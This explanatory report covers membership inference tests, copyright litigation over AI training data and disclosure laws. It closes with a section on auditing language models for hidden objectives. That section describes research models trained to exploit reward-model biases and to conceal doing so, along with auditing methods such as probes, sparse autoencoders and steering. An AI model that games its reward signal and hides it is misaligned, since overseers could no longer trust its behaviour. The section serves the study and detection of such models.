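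None of those attacks used a reference model, so they might have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger attack. They trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and about 1 billion weights, on web text. Each model was trained on a random half of a fixed pool of documents, so for every document, some reference models were trained on it and some weren't. For each document, the attack compares the inspected model's loss with the typical loss in both groups. The main experiments used 128 reference models per attack.

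With one pass through a training set of the usual size for each model, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. The best result came from a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model scored only 0.553. Repeating the training data helped more, and a model with 140 million weights reached 0.797 after ten passes. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, and so seemed most likely to be members, 287 were non-members. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the other 713, which were members, in a realistic number of tries. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90 percent chance of success.

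These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the results don't seem to differ much for larger ones. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, until a blind classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance. The two best attacks averaged 0.68. One of them, from 2021, just compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks it.

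The data made more difference than the method. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on purpose-built collections of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. A flawed benchmark can make a test look worse as well as better. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, the scores changed unpredictably. On one collection of mathematical web pages, one attack's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31.

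The most informative experiment so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026), which repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the data and their order. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real texts, and matched the two documents in each pair on source, length and difficulty. They chose one document from each pair at random and inserted it into the training data in place of some of the original text. The institute's own model was an almost perfect reference, because its training data were identical except for these replacements.

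For documents inserted once, the effect was small but clear. On average, training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 percent relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. The AUC was 0.767. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. Adjusting for noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8 percent. Short question-and-answer posts were easier to detect, and the test caught 52 percent of them when the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

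Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect training on the inserted documents about 80 percent of the time. Matching that detection rate took 14 pairs when the reference was another official run with the data in a different order, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before this stage. After assistant training, 89 percent of the average effect remained. A publisher with many similar texts is therefore better placed to detect training on them than a novelist with one book, provided the publisher also has comparable texts that the developer certainly didn't use.

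### How often a positive result is right

Even a known false-alarm rate doesn't show how far to trust a positive result, because that also depends on how many of the tested documents are members. Suppose a test catches 10 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. Someone runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 100 are members. The test flags 10 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 10 of the 109 flagged documents, about 9 percent, are really members. In general:

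share of flags that are correct = *t* × *m* ÷ (*t* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

Here *t* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* is the share of tested documents that were in the training data. The table applies the formula to this example and to the 3.8 percent detection rate that Banaei and colleagues found, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in both cases.

| Members among the tested documents | Correct flags if the test catches 10% | Correct flags if it catches 3.8% |
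|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 91% | 79% |

Someone screening many web pages for members is near the top of the table. An author who knows that her book was in a pirated collection, and that the developer probably used that collection, may be near the bottom, where a positive result is fairly good evidence. But she will probably get a negative result, which is very weak evidence. If she initially thought membership was 50 percent likely, a negative result from the 10 percent test should lower that only to about 48 percent.

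### Why outsiders can't measure the false-alarm rate

These calculations all assume that the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. The relevant rate for an accusation is the chance that the test would flag this particular document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that directly would require retraining the model many times without the document. Outsiders don't have the data or the exact procedure, and even if they did, they could hardly afford the training.

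Researchers usually estimate a test's false-alarm rate by running it on other documents that the model can't have seen and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show how wrong this estimate can be. In their example, an accident of training gives one article a very low loss in half of all training runs that exclude it, while other unseen articles never get such a low loss. Tests on the other articles would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero, but the true rate for this article is 50 percent. Using newer articles for the comparison also brings back the date problem. Articles from just after the model's cutoff reduce that problem, but then the method works only for documents from just before the cutoff, and the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff.

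Another proposal is to compare a published text with its author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write online. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" because of encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites. The test would then flag the novels even though they were not in the training data.

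Banaei and colleagues have since found that scientific papers they had not inserted into the training data still became about 4 percent more probable per token than under the reference model, apparently because the altered data contained other papers from the same archive. This increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper from that archive. Testing more documents doesn't correct for an unsuitable comparison group. When the researchers compared groups of 13 papers they had not inserted with unseen question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

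"Cannot prove" is slightly too strong for fully open models, since the second official run of OLMo 2 worked almost as well as the ideal reference. But anyone can search their training data directly, so there is little need for a statistical test. The argument holds for closed models, although Zhang and colleagues accept the extraction of long passages as proof.

### Planting random text in advance

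Another test has a false-alarm rate that the owner of a text can calculate without knowing anything about how the model was trained. Before publishing an article, she generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to include in the article, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, she ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns to each.

If the article wasn't in the training data, the model doesn't depend on which string she drew, so the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. More generally, if she draws from *N* strings and counts any of the top *k* places as a positive result, the false-alarm rate is at most *k*/*N*. The model may well rank one string first for some odd reason, but she is unlikely to have drawn that string. Because she drew at random, the other strings provide the fair comparison that researchers had tried to get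 by finding comparable non-members.

This only works if the draw is random and the string doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A memorable phrase would fail because people might quote it and recreate the Harry Potter problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding meaningless text in a web page's code, and give the example of attaching a random nine-digit number to each news article. The owner would be wise to deposit the full list and the result of the draw with someone independent, so that nobody can accuse her of picking the string afterwards.

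Some tests require token probabilities, which many companies withhold. A watermark that spreads a random pattern through ordinary prose can avoid this requirement. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) chose word pairs at random and made small edits so that each pair appeared together more often. They then looked for the same pairs in text that the model generated, which requires only black-box access. The method worked on fine-tuned models even when marked text made up less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

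A mark added in the main phase of training is harder to detect because it is mixed with far more other text. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports a watermark that was still measurable after further training on 5 billion tokens, but the main training phase of OLMo 2 1B used 4 trillion tokens, 800 times as many.

### Limits of planted text

A test with a low false-alarm rate can still miss documents that were in the training data, because a model may learn almost nothing from a planted string that appears only once. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the detection rate for scientific papers was 6 percent after one copy, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from small samples. The method in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore repeats each planted sequence many times.

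Repetition makes the planted text vulnerable to deduplication, the routine removal of repeated material before training. Removing duplicate documents does not affect the traps, but removing duplicate sequences within and across documents makes them ineffective. The traps' designers considered this a limited threat because removing sequences is expensive and can make the model worse at some tasks. Owners can also vary the copies. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) reports that replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, and that such variation can make the copies very hard to deduplicate.

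Rewriting the training data is probably a more serious threat. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the documents' meaning, and found that ordinary membership tests became much less accurate. Paraphrasing would presumably delete a meaningless planted string altogether. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting sequences that human readers and automated scanners won't notice, but paraphrasing could still remove them.

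False matches also become likely when many people use the method. If 1,000 owners each run a 1-in-1,000 test on a model that used none of their texts, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 percent. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports the same problem with marked images, where a method that seems reliable for one claimant can produce false claims when many owners test the same model. Drawing the planted string from a million candidates would make accidental matches very rare, but the model would then have to learn that string well enough for it to stand out from the others.

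The main limitation of planted strings is that the owner has to add them before the developer collects the text. They may help a newspaper with the articles it will publish next year, but they cannot help a novelist whose book has been in Books3 since 2020. If extraction also fails, she needs the developer's records. Ertan and colleagues note that the court's 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

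## Copyright lawsuits and training-data disclosure laws

A lawsuit can force a developer to open its records. During discovery, a stage of civil cases in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. The best-known AI case began on 27 December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of copying millions of its articles. Other news publishers also sued, and their cases now run alongside those of book authors in a federal court in Manhattan. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

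### Searching OpenAI's training data

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how much of its work was in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data. That September it told Wang that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. Wang ordered OpenAI to set it up.

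Rules for such rooms mostly follow those for inspecting a rival's source code, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains in *Discovery of training data in AI litigation*. OpenAI agreed to one of the first sets of these rules with a group of authors in California. Under those rules, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), visitors were given a computer with no network connection and could take notes but not copy data.

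The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) gives the steps in more detail. It covers data Microsoft held from the later phase of training OpenAI's models, so the sandbox rules may have differed in places.

1. The publishers name each inspector at least five business days ahead. Each inspector signs a non-disclosure agreement, shows government identification and signs in and out.
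2. Inspectors work on a secured laptop in a secure room, without phones, cameras or storage devices. Long searches can run overnight.
3. If they need other software, they supply a licensed copy seven days in advance, and Microsoft has to approve it.
4. They type notes on a separate computer. They may record file names, the number of hits and match scores, but no training text. Microsoft may watch from outside the room.
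5. To take any text away, they save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft has seven business days to hand it over or object, and a judge settles whatever the two sides can't.

The protective order, the court order that governs confidential evidence, treats everything the inspectors see as "attorneys' eyes only." In the authors' cases, the *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) reserves that label for material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm. An expert can therefore count the Times articles in a dataset and give the number to the court, but generally can't show the list to an editor at the Times.

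The sandbox worked badly. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI also refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. Austin (2024), on the blog eDiscovery Today, relays a report that OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the publishers' two virtual machines on 14 November 2024, after the publishers' team had spent over 150 hours searching on the machines. OpenAI recovered some of the data, but eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* describes what it recovered as incomplete.

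OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using for storage. It also says that no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. In both accounts, the inspectors' work was stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled. The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

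More seriously, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI could search its training data all along. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified for a second time in April 2026, after fact discovery had closed. The plaintiffs say he revealed that OpenAI, in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, had built tools to search the data for their content and had identified the Times texts that a model was likely to reproduce. If so, OpenAI already had much of the information that the experts had flown to San Francisco to find.

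OpenAI told the court that Giraffe addressed a different but closely related question. It accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The sanctions motion is one side's account, but Wang had already found that objections during Monaco's first testimony "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and had ordered Monaco to testify again. Outsiders can't establish much more, because most of Monaco's testimony about the searches is redacted in the public copy of the motion.

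### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for ordinary users, which extraction experiments don't measure. In May 2024 they asked for conversation logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that the two sides would need to use a sample, because it stores old logs compressed and can't search them without decompressing them. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted.

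Meanwhile, OpenAI was still deleting logs. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly attacked the order as a threat to privacy. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the ongoing requirement as of 26 September.

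That October the publishers asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI refused. OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal to Stein that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and numbers but leaves the substance of the conversations. It argued that a user's account of her finances or immigration status is still private without her name, and that she has no say in the case. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs. It proposed finding the relevant conversations by using search terms and matching strings of words. The publishers themselves estimated that these made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the total, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample's 20 million conversations.

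In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She considered the protective order and the de-identification sufficient, and noted that Anthropic had handed over a full sample of 5 million records in a music publishers' case. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had done so voluntarily. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she added that even conversations without any news content were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. That defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

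Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people in the wiretapping case OpenAI relied on, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

OpenAI had a good privacy argument, and the judges answered it mainly by relying on the protective order. But under OpenAI's alternative, the publishers would have had to rely on agreed search terms, and a search for known phrases doesn't show how the rest of the sample was used. OpenAI proposed covering the rest with labels that software assigns to conversations, but the publishers would have had little way to check those labels.

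OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended. By the publishers' count, OpenAI had also replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had kept deleting logs. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, all from before it introduced a filter to block reproduction of copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

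In January 2024 OpenAI publicly called the reproduction of articles "a rare bug", a phrase that the News Plaintiffs quote in their motion. Even if the logs show that reproduction is rare in ordinary use, that is poor evidence of what the weights contain. The publishers also dispute the sample, saying that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

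### The state of the New York case

Nearly three years after the New York Times sued OpenAI, the court hasn't decided whether training on the newspaper's articles was lawful. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but he had not ruled by early November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the US government is among those supporting OpenAI's fair use defence.

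He also set a separate timetable for the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs and its use of articles fetched from the web. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, reports that the publishers had until 25 November to pursue those claims at this stage, with OpenAI's opposition due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December. Summary judgment for either side could end much of the case. Otherwise, the disputed facts go to a jury.

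### Are weights a copy? Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts issued opposite rulings within a week of each other on whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy of a protected work.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". GEMA had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics, with web search off, and received long passages that closely matched the originals. OpenAI didn't dispute that the lyrics had been in the training data. It argued that a model stores only what it has learned from the training data as a whole, and that the user who types a prompt is responsible for the answer.

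The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November. It compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that texts of that length and complexity could not have matched by chance, so the models must have memorised them. The court held that this memorisation counted as reproduction under German copyright law and the EU directive behind it, which cover copies "in any form". This applied even though the lyrics were spread over the weights as probabilities, because a work can be fixed in a medium even if people need a machine to perceive it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the company had chosen the data and trained the models, and the simple prompts had not dictated the words.

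German law allows copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made while assembling a training dataset. But it found that the exception does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, because keeping a whole work goes beyond extracting information from it.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Stability accepted that the training images included Getty photographs. But Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability had blocked the prompts used to generate them.

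The remaining part of Getty's main copyright claim concerned imports. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids importing an "infringing copy" into the country or distributing one there, and it treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because making them had involved copying its photographs, but it did not claim that the weights contained any of them.

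The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty on 4 November that an "article" can be something intangible, such as a file. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. In an earlier case about a games console, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy because it briefly held the game. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed under the influence of the photographs but had never held them. (Getty won a narrow trade mark claim, over pictures from early versions that bore its watermarks.)

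| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (text) | Stable Diffusion (images) |
| Evidence about the weights | Lyrics that came out after simple prompts | No claim that the weights held copies |
| Legal question | Do the weights contain a reproduction? | Is the model an imported "infringing copy"? |
| Answer | Yes, for the nine lyrics | No |
| Appeal | Open to appeal when the court ruled | Judge gave permission in December 2025 |

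The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. Smith did not have to decide how the law would treat a model proven to have memorised a work, so a British claimant with evidence like GEMA's could still argue the point. Such evidence exists for Stable Diffusion too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to extract several hundred thousand heavily duplicated training images from an early version and recovered about a hundred. But this doesn't help a photo agency unless it can show the same for its own photographs.

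The law is still disputed. Getty argued that copying during training makes the finished model infringing even if nothing recoverable remains in it. If the Court of Appeal accepts that, claimants in Britain won't need to extract anything from the model, because their cases will depend on what the developer copied rather than what the weights contain. Under the Munich approach, a claimant has to show that the model contains her own work, which is far easier for a songwriter with a famous chorus than for most novelists.

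Neither court looked inside the weights. The Munich court inferred what they contained from the model's outputs. Its reasoning is sound for long passages that a model reproduces exactly, but a court that followed it strictly would have trouble with text that a model has memorised and almost never produces.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

Some laws now require developers to publish information about their training data without anyone having to sue. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The required items include:

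- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it and first used it

The law does not define "high-level", and it contains no penalty of its own.

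xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. It argued that the choice, size and cleaning of its datasets are trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague for a developer to know how much it must disclose.

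In March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally, without showing that it used datasets its competitors lacked or cleaned them in some unusual way. On the free-speech claim, he observed that the law requires xAI to disclose facts about its datasets, not its opinions of them. The ruling is preliminary, so xAI could still win with more specific evidence.

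xAI's two main complaints pull against each other. If "high-level" is vague enough to leave a developer guessing, the developer can probably satisfy it with a general description that reveals no secrets. A court could resolve the vagueness by requiring more detail, and the trade-secret argument would then be much stronger. The mere name of a common source such as Wikipedia is hardly a secret, but a list of every source with its share of the training mix might well be worth something to a competitor.

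### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's preamble says the summary should help copyright holders exercise their rights, but should also protect trade secrets and be broad in scope rather than technically detailed.

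Developers begin the template by ticking a wide band for the size of their training data. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Developers then name the large public datasets they used and describe others more generally. They list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. They also state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text from other models, and how they respected websites' opt-outs from data mining.

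Hugging Face, which hosts open models, filled in the template for its own SmolLM3, a small language model trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The summary is useful mainly because SmolLM3's main web datasets, such as FineWeb2, are public, so a rights holder who learns their names can download them and search for her own text.

A developer that built its datasets privately can give the same kind of answer without making it possible to search them. In the system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI described the training data as publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. That description fits almost any commercial model, though OpenAI did not write it for the EU template, which requires more. The table compares what the two laws require developers to disclose with what a novelist would want to know.

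| Her question | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Was my book in the data? | Not answered | Not answered, unless a named dataset is public and she can search it |
| Where did the copy come from? | Sources in general terms | A large public dataset or a heavily scraped domain, if it came from one |
| Did the developer pay anyone? | Whether it bought or licensed datasets | Whether it licensed data, but not for which books |
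| Has the model memorised my book? | Not answered | Not answered |

A newspaper can learn more from the summary, because its articles sit on its own domain, which may be on the list. A novel seldom has a domain. If the developer took it from a pirate library, the library's address might appear, which would be a strong hint but would not identify any title. If the summary leaves the library out, only someone with the developer's records can find the omission, and the novelist again needs a court or a regulator with the power to ask for them.

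### The limits of a lawsuit

Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic* established that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, which neither a public summary nor a test of the model could have shown. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and authors could search a public list for their own titles. The list is an incomplete record of what Anthropic had, because a book had to meet conditions such as timely US copyright registration to be included. It also doesn't show which books Claude can recite.

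A court can order a reluctant developer to keep evidence and can recall a badly prepared witness, as Wang did with Monaco. An evaluator who visits under a contract has neither power. But a claimant needs a plausible legal claim and a great deal of money. The New York publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences on the discovery disputes behind their sanctions motion alone. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars". A novelist could not pay for that alone, which is why authors usually sue as a group.

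The experts who examine the evidence work for one side or the other, so they have good reason to look hard but also to present whatever helps their client. According to OpenAI, the publishers withdrew a study in October 2026 after it emerged that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing it. Cross-examination is supposed to expose undisclosed funding, and the opposing side did catch it here.

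The public sees much less than the court. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) notes that the publishers' 76-page brief of October 2026 is public only in redacted form, with the full text under seal. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) is also redacted. The protective order prevents the experts who searched OpenAI's training data from telling anyone else what they found. Stein may therefore decide the case on search results that no other author, researcher or regulator can read. The findings will also be old by then, because the main sample of logs came from conversations with models that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

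## Finding hidden objectives planted in test models

No document lists the goals that training has given a model, so researchers who look for hidden goals have trouble judging their tools. If a tool finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the tool may have missed it. Researchers therefore practise on models in which a colleague has planted an objective, so that they can check their answers. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

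### Anthropic's blind audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to find it.

The test model's hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models. These are programs that score a model's answers during the later phase of training, and a model can earn a high score by exploiting their flaws instead of answering well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of planting the objective.

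1. The researchers trained the model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

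The other five biases served as a check, because nobody had rewarded the model for acting on them. The model acted on them too, so it had learned something more general than a list of separate habits.

The four teams had three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (a tool for reading activations), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

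This result is a weaker argument for deeper access than it seems, because it rests on a single failed team. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Later work suggests it was mostly the data. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, repeated the audit in 2025 with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the test model's own training data and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful tool may have been in effect a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

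### Searching the data and probing activations

The simplest method is to search the training data for a term such as "reward model" and read the results. This requires access to the developer's data, and it only works if particular documents caused the behaviour and the auditor looks in the right place. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with newer AI agents, the agents given only the first-stage text did better than those given all the training data. Those with all the data mostly searched the later training examples, where they expected misbehaviour to start, while the others searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

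The remaining methods need white-box access. A model computes in successive steps called layers, and at each layer its activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, written here as *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this list as its input. To build one for deception, an auditor collects honest and deceptive answers, records *h* for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

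probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The auditor then applies the formula to new answers. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be a difference in style. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a deception probe correctly flagged one dishonest model but also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditor also has to choose examples of a particular behavior to train a probe, and so must suspect deception before looking for it.

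### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It relies on the hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises, that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in. The concepts overlap, and each single number takes part in many of them. The autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to untangle them by describing every activation as the sum of a few directions from a long list:

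encoding: *f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

reconstruction: *ĥ* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the *W* and *b* values to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A feature is one entry of *f* together with its direction, the matching column of *W*_dec. Suppose the entries of *f* are 3 for a feature that responds to recipes, 2 for one that responds to chocolate, and 0 for all others. The reconstruction is then three times the recipe direction plus twice the chocolate direction, plus the constant *b*_dec.

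An autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, which can be wrong. Concepts that are rare in the autoencoder's own training text may not get a feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on general text and applied it to the 2025 test model. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which the auditor needed to find.

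### Steering

Steering means changing the activations and watching what happens to the output. The auditor runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, for example with honest and dishonest answers, and takes the difference Δ between the average activations. Adding it while the model writes pushes the output in that direction:

*h* → *h* + αΔ

Here α sets the strength. Steering gives the auditor evidence about causes, but it requires the ability to alter activations as well as read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. When they altered the activations at the end of the first line, the couplet ended with "mouse" or "house" instead in about half the attempts. But strong steering can also create the behaviour the auditor is looking for. In the AuditBench tests described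 below, models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

### Turning activations into text

Two newer tools give their findings in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before the activations. An auditor can then ask the oracle what secret word a model is hiding.

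The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't need a question. One copy of the inspected model, the verbaliser (AV), writes a description *z* of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor (AR), tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

error = ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *z* = AV(*h*)

The trained versions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The formula does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries, but the descriptions still contain made-up claims. One description wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rabbit. An auditor can catch that error by rereading the prompt, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Broad themes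 were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

Activation oracles have the same weakness and rarely express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of these problems to the standard training recipe and offers partial remedies. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that extended training can make these autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

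Computing power is another limit. For a 27-billion-weight model, the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the finished tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

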